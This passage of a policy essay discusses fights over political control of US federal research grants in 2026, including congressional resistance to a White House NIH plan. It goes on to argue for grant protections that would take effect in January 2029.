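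Some politicians have been more consistent. In September 2026 Trump told officials to draft an order creating a board of political appointees with a direct role in NIH grants. According to Steptoe, the White House dropped the plan within days, after Republican senator Susan Collins and senior Democrats objected. Lisa Murkowski, another Republican senator, is working on protections for scientific research grants. Collins and Murkowski are resisting a president of their own party, which is better evidence of principle than opposing a rival would be.

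In November more than 100 organisations, including the Association of American Universities, wrote to Congress defending Congress's control of federal money "regardless of which party controls the executive branch". Inside Higher Ed's *Coalition Warns Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (2026) reports their complaint that the NSF and the Education Department had proposed rules mirroring the one Congress had temporarily blocked. Universities have an interest in the outcome because they receive much of the money, but their argument does not depend on supporting the research.

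A Democratic president who took office in January 2029 might inherit grants that Trump's appointees had approved, including studies of "woke" chatbots and X-Labs contracts worth tens of millions of dollars a year. If she cancelled them because of their politics, she would repeat what the NSF did in 2025. If she honoured them all, she would reward an administration that had rushed out long awards in its last months. She could reasonably review any award that had skipped expert assessment, as long as she applied the same test to grants she liked.

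Congress could make such restraint easier by passing the protections before anyone knows who will benefit. Akin expects that the new Democratic majorities may use the 2027 spending bills to limit Vought's agenda. Protections aimed at one budget director would look partisan, and Republicans would have good reason to remove them later. A law passed in 2027 that took effect in January 2029 would bind a president not yet known. Each party would have to consider how it would want a president from the other party to act, but researchers would go without the law's protection for two more years.
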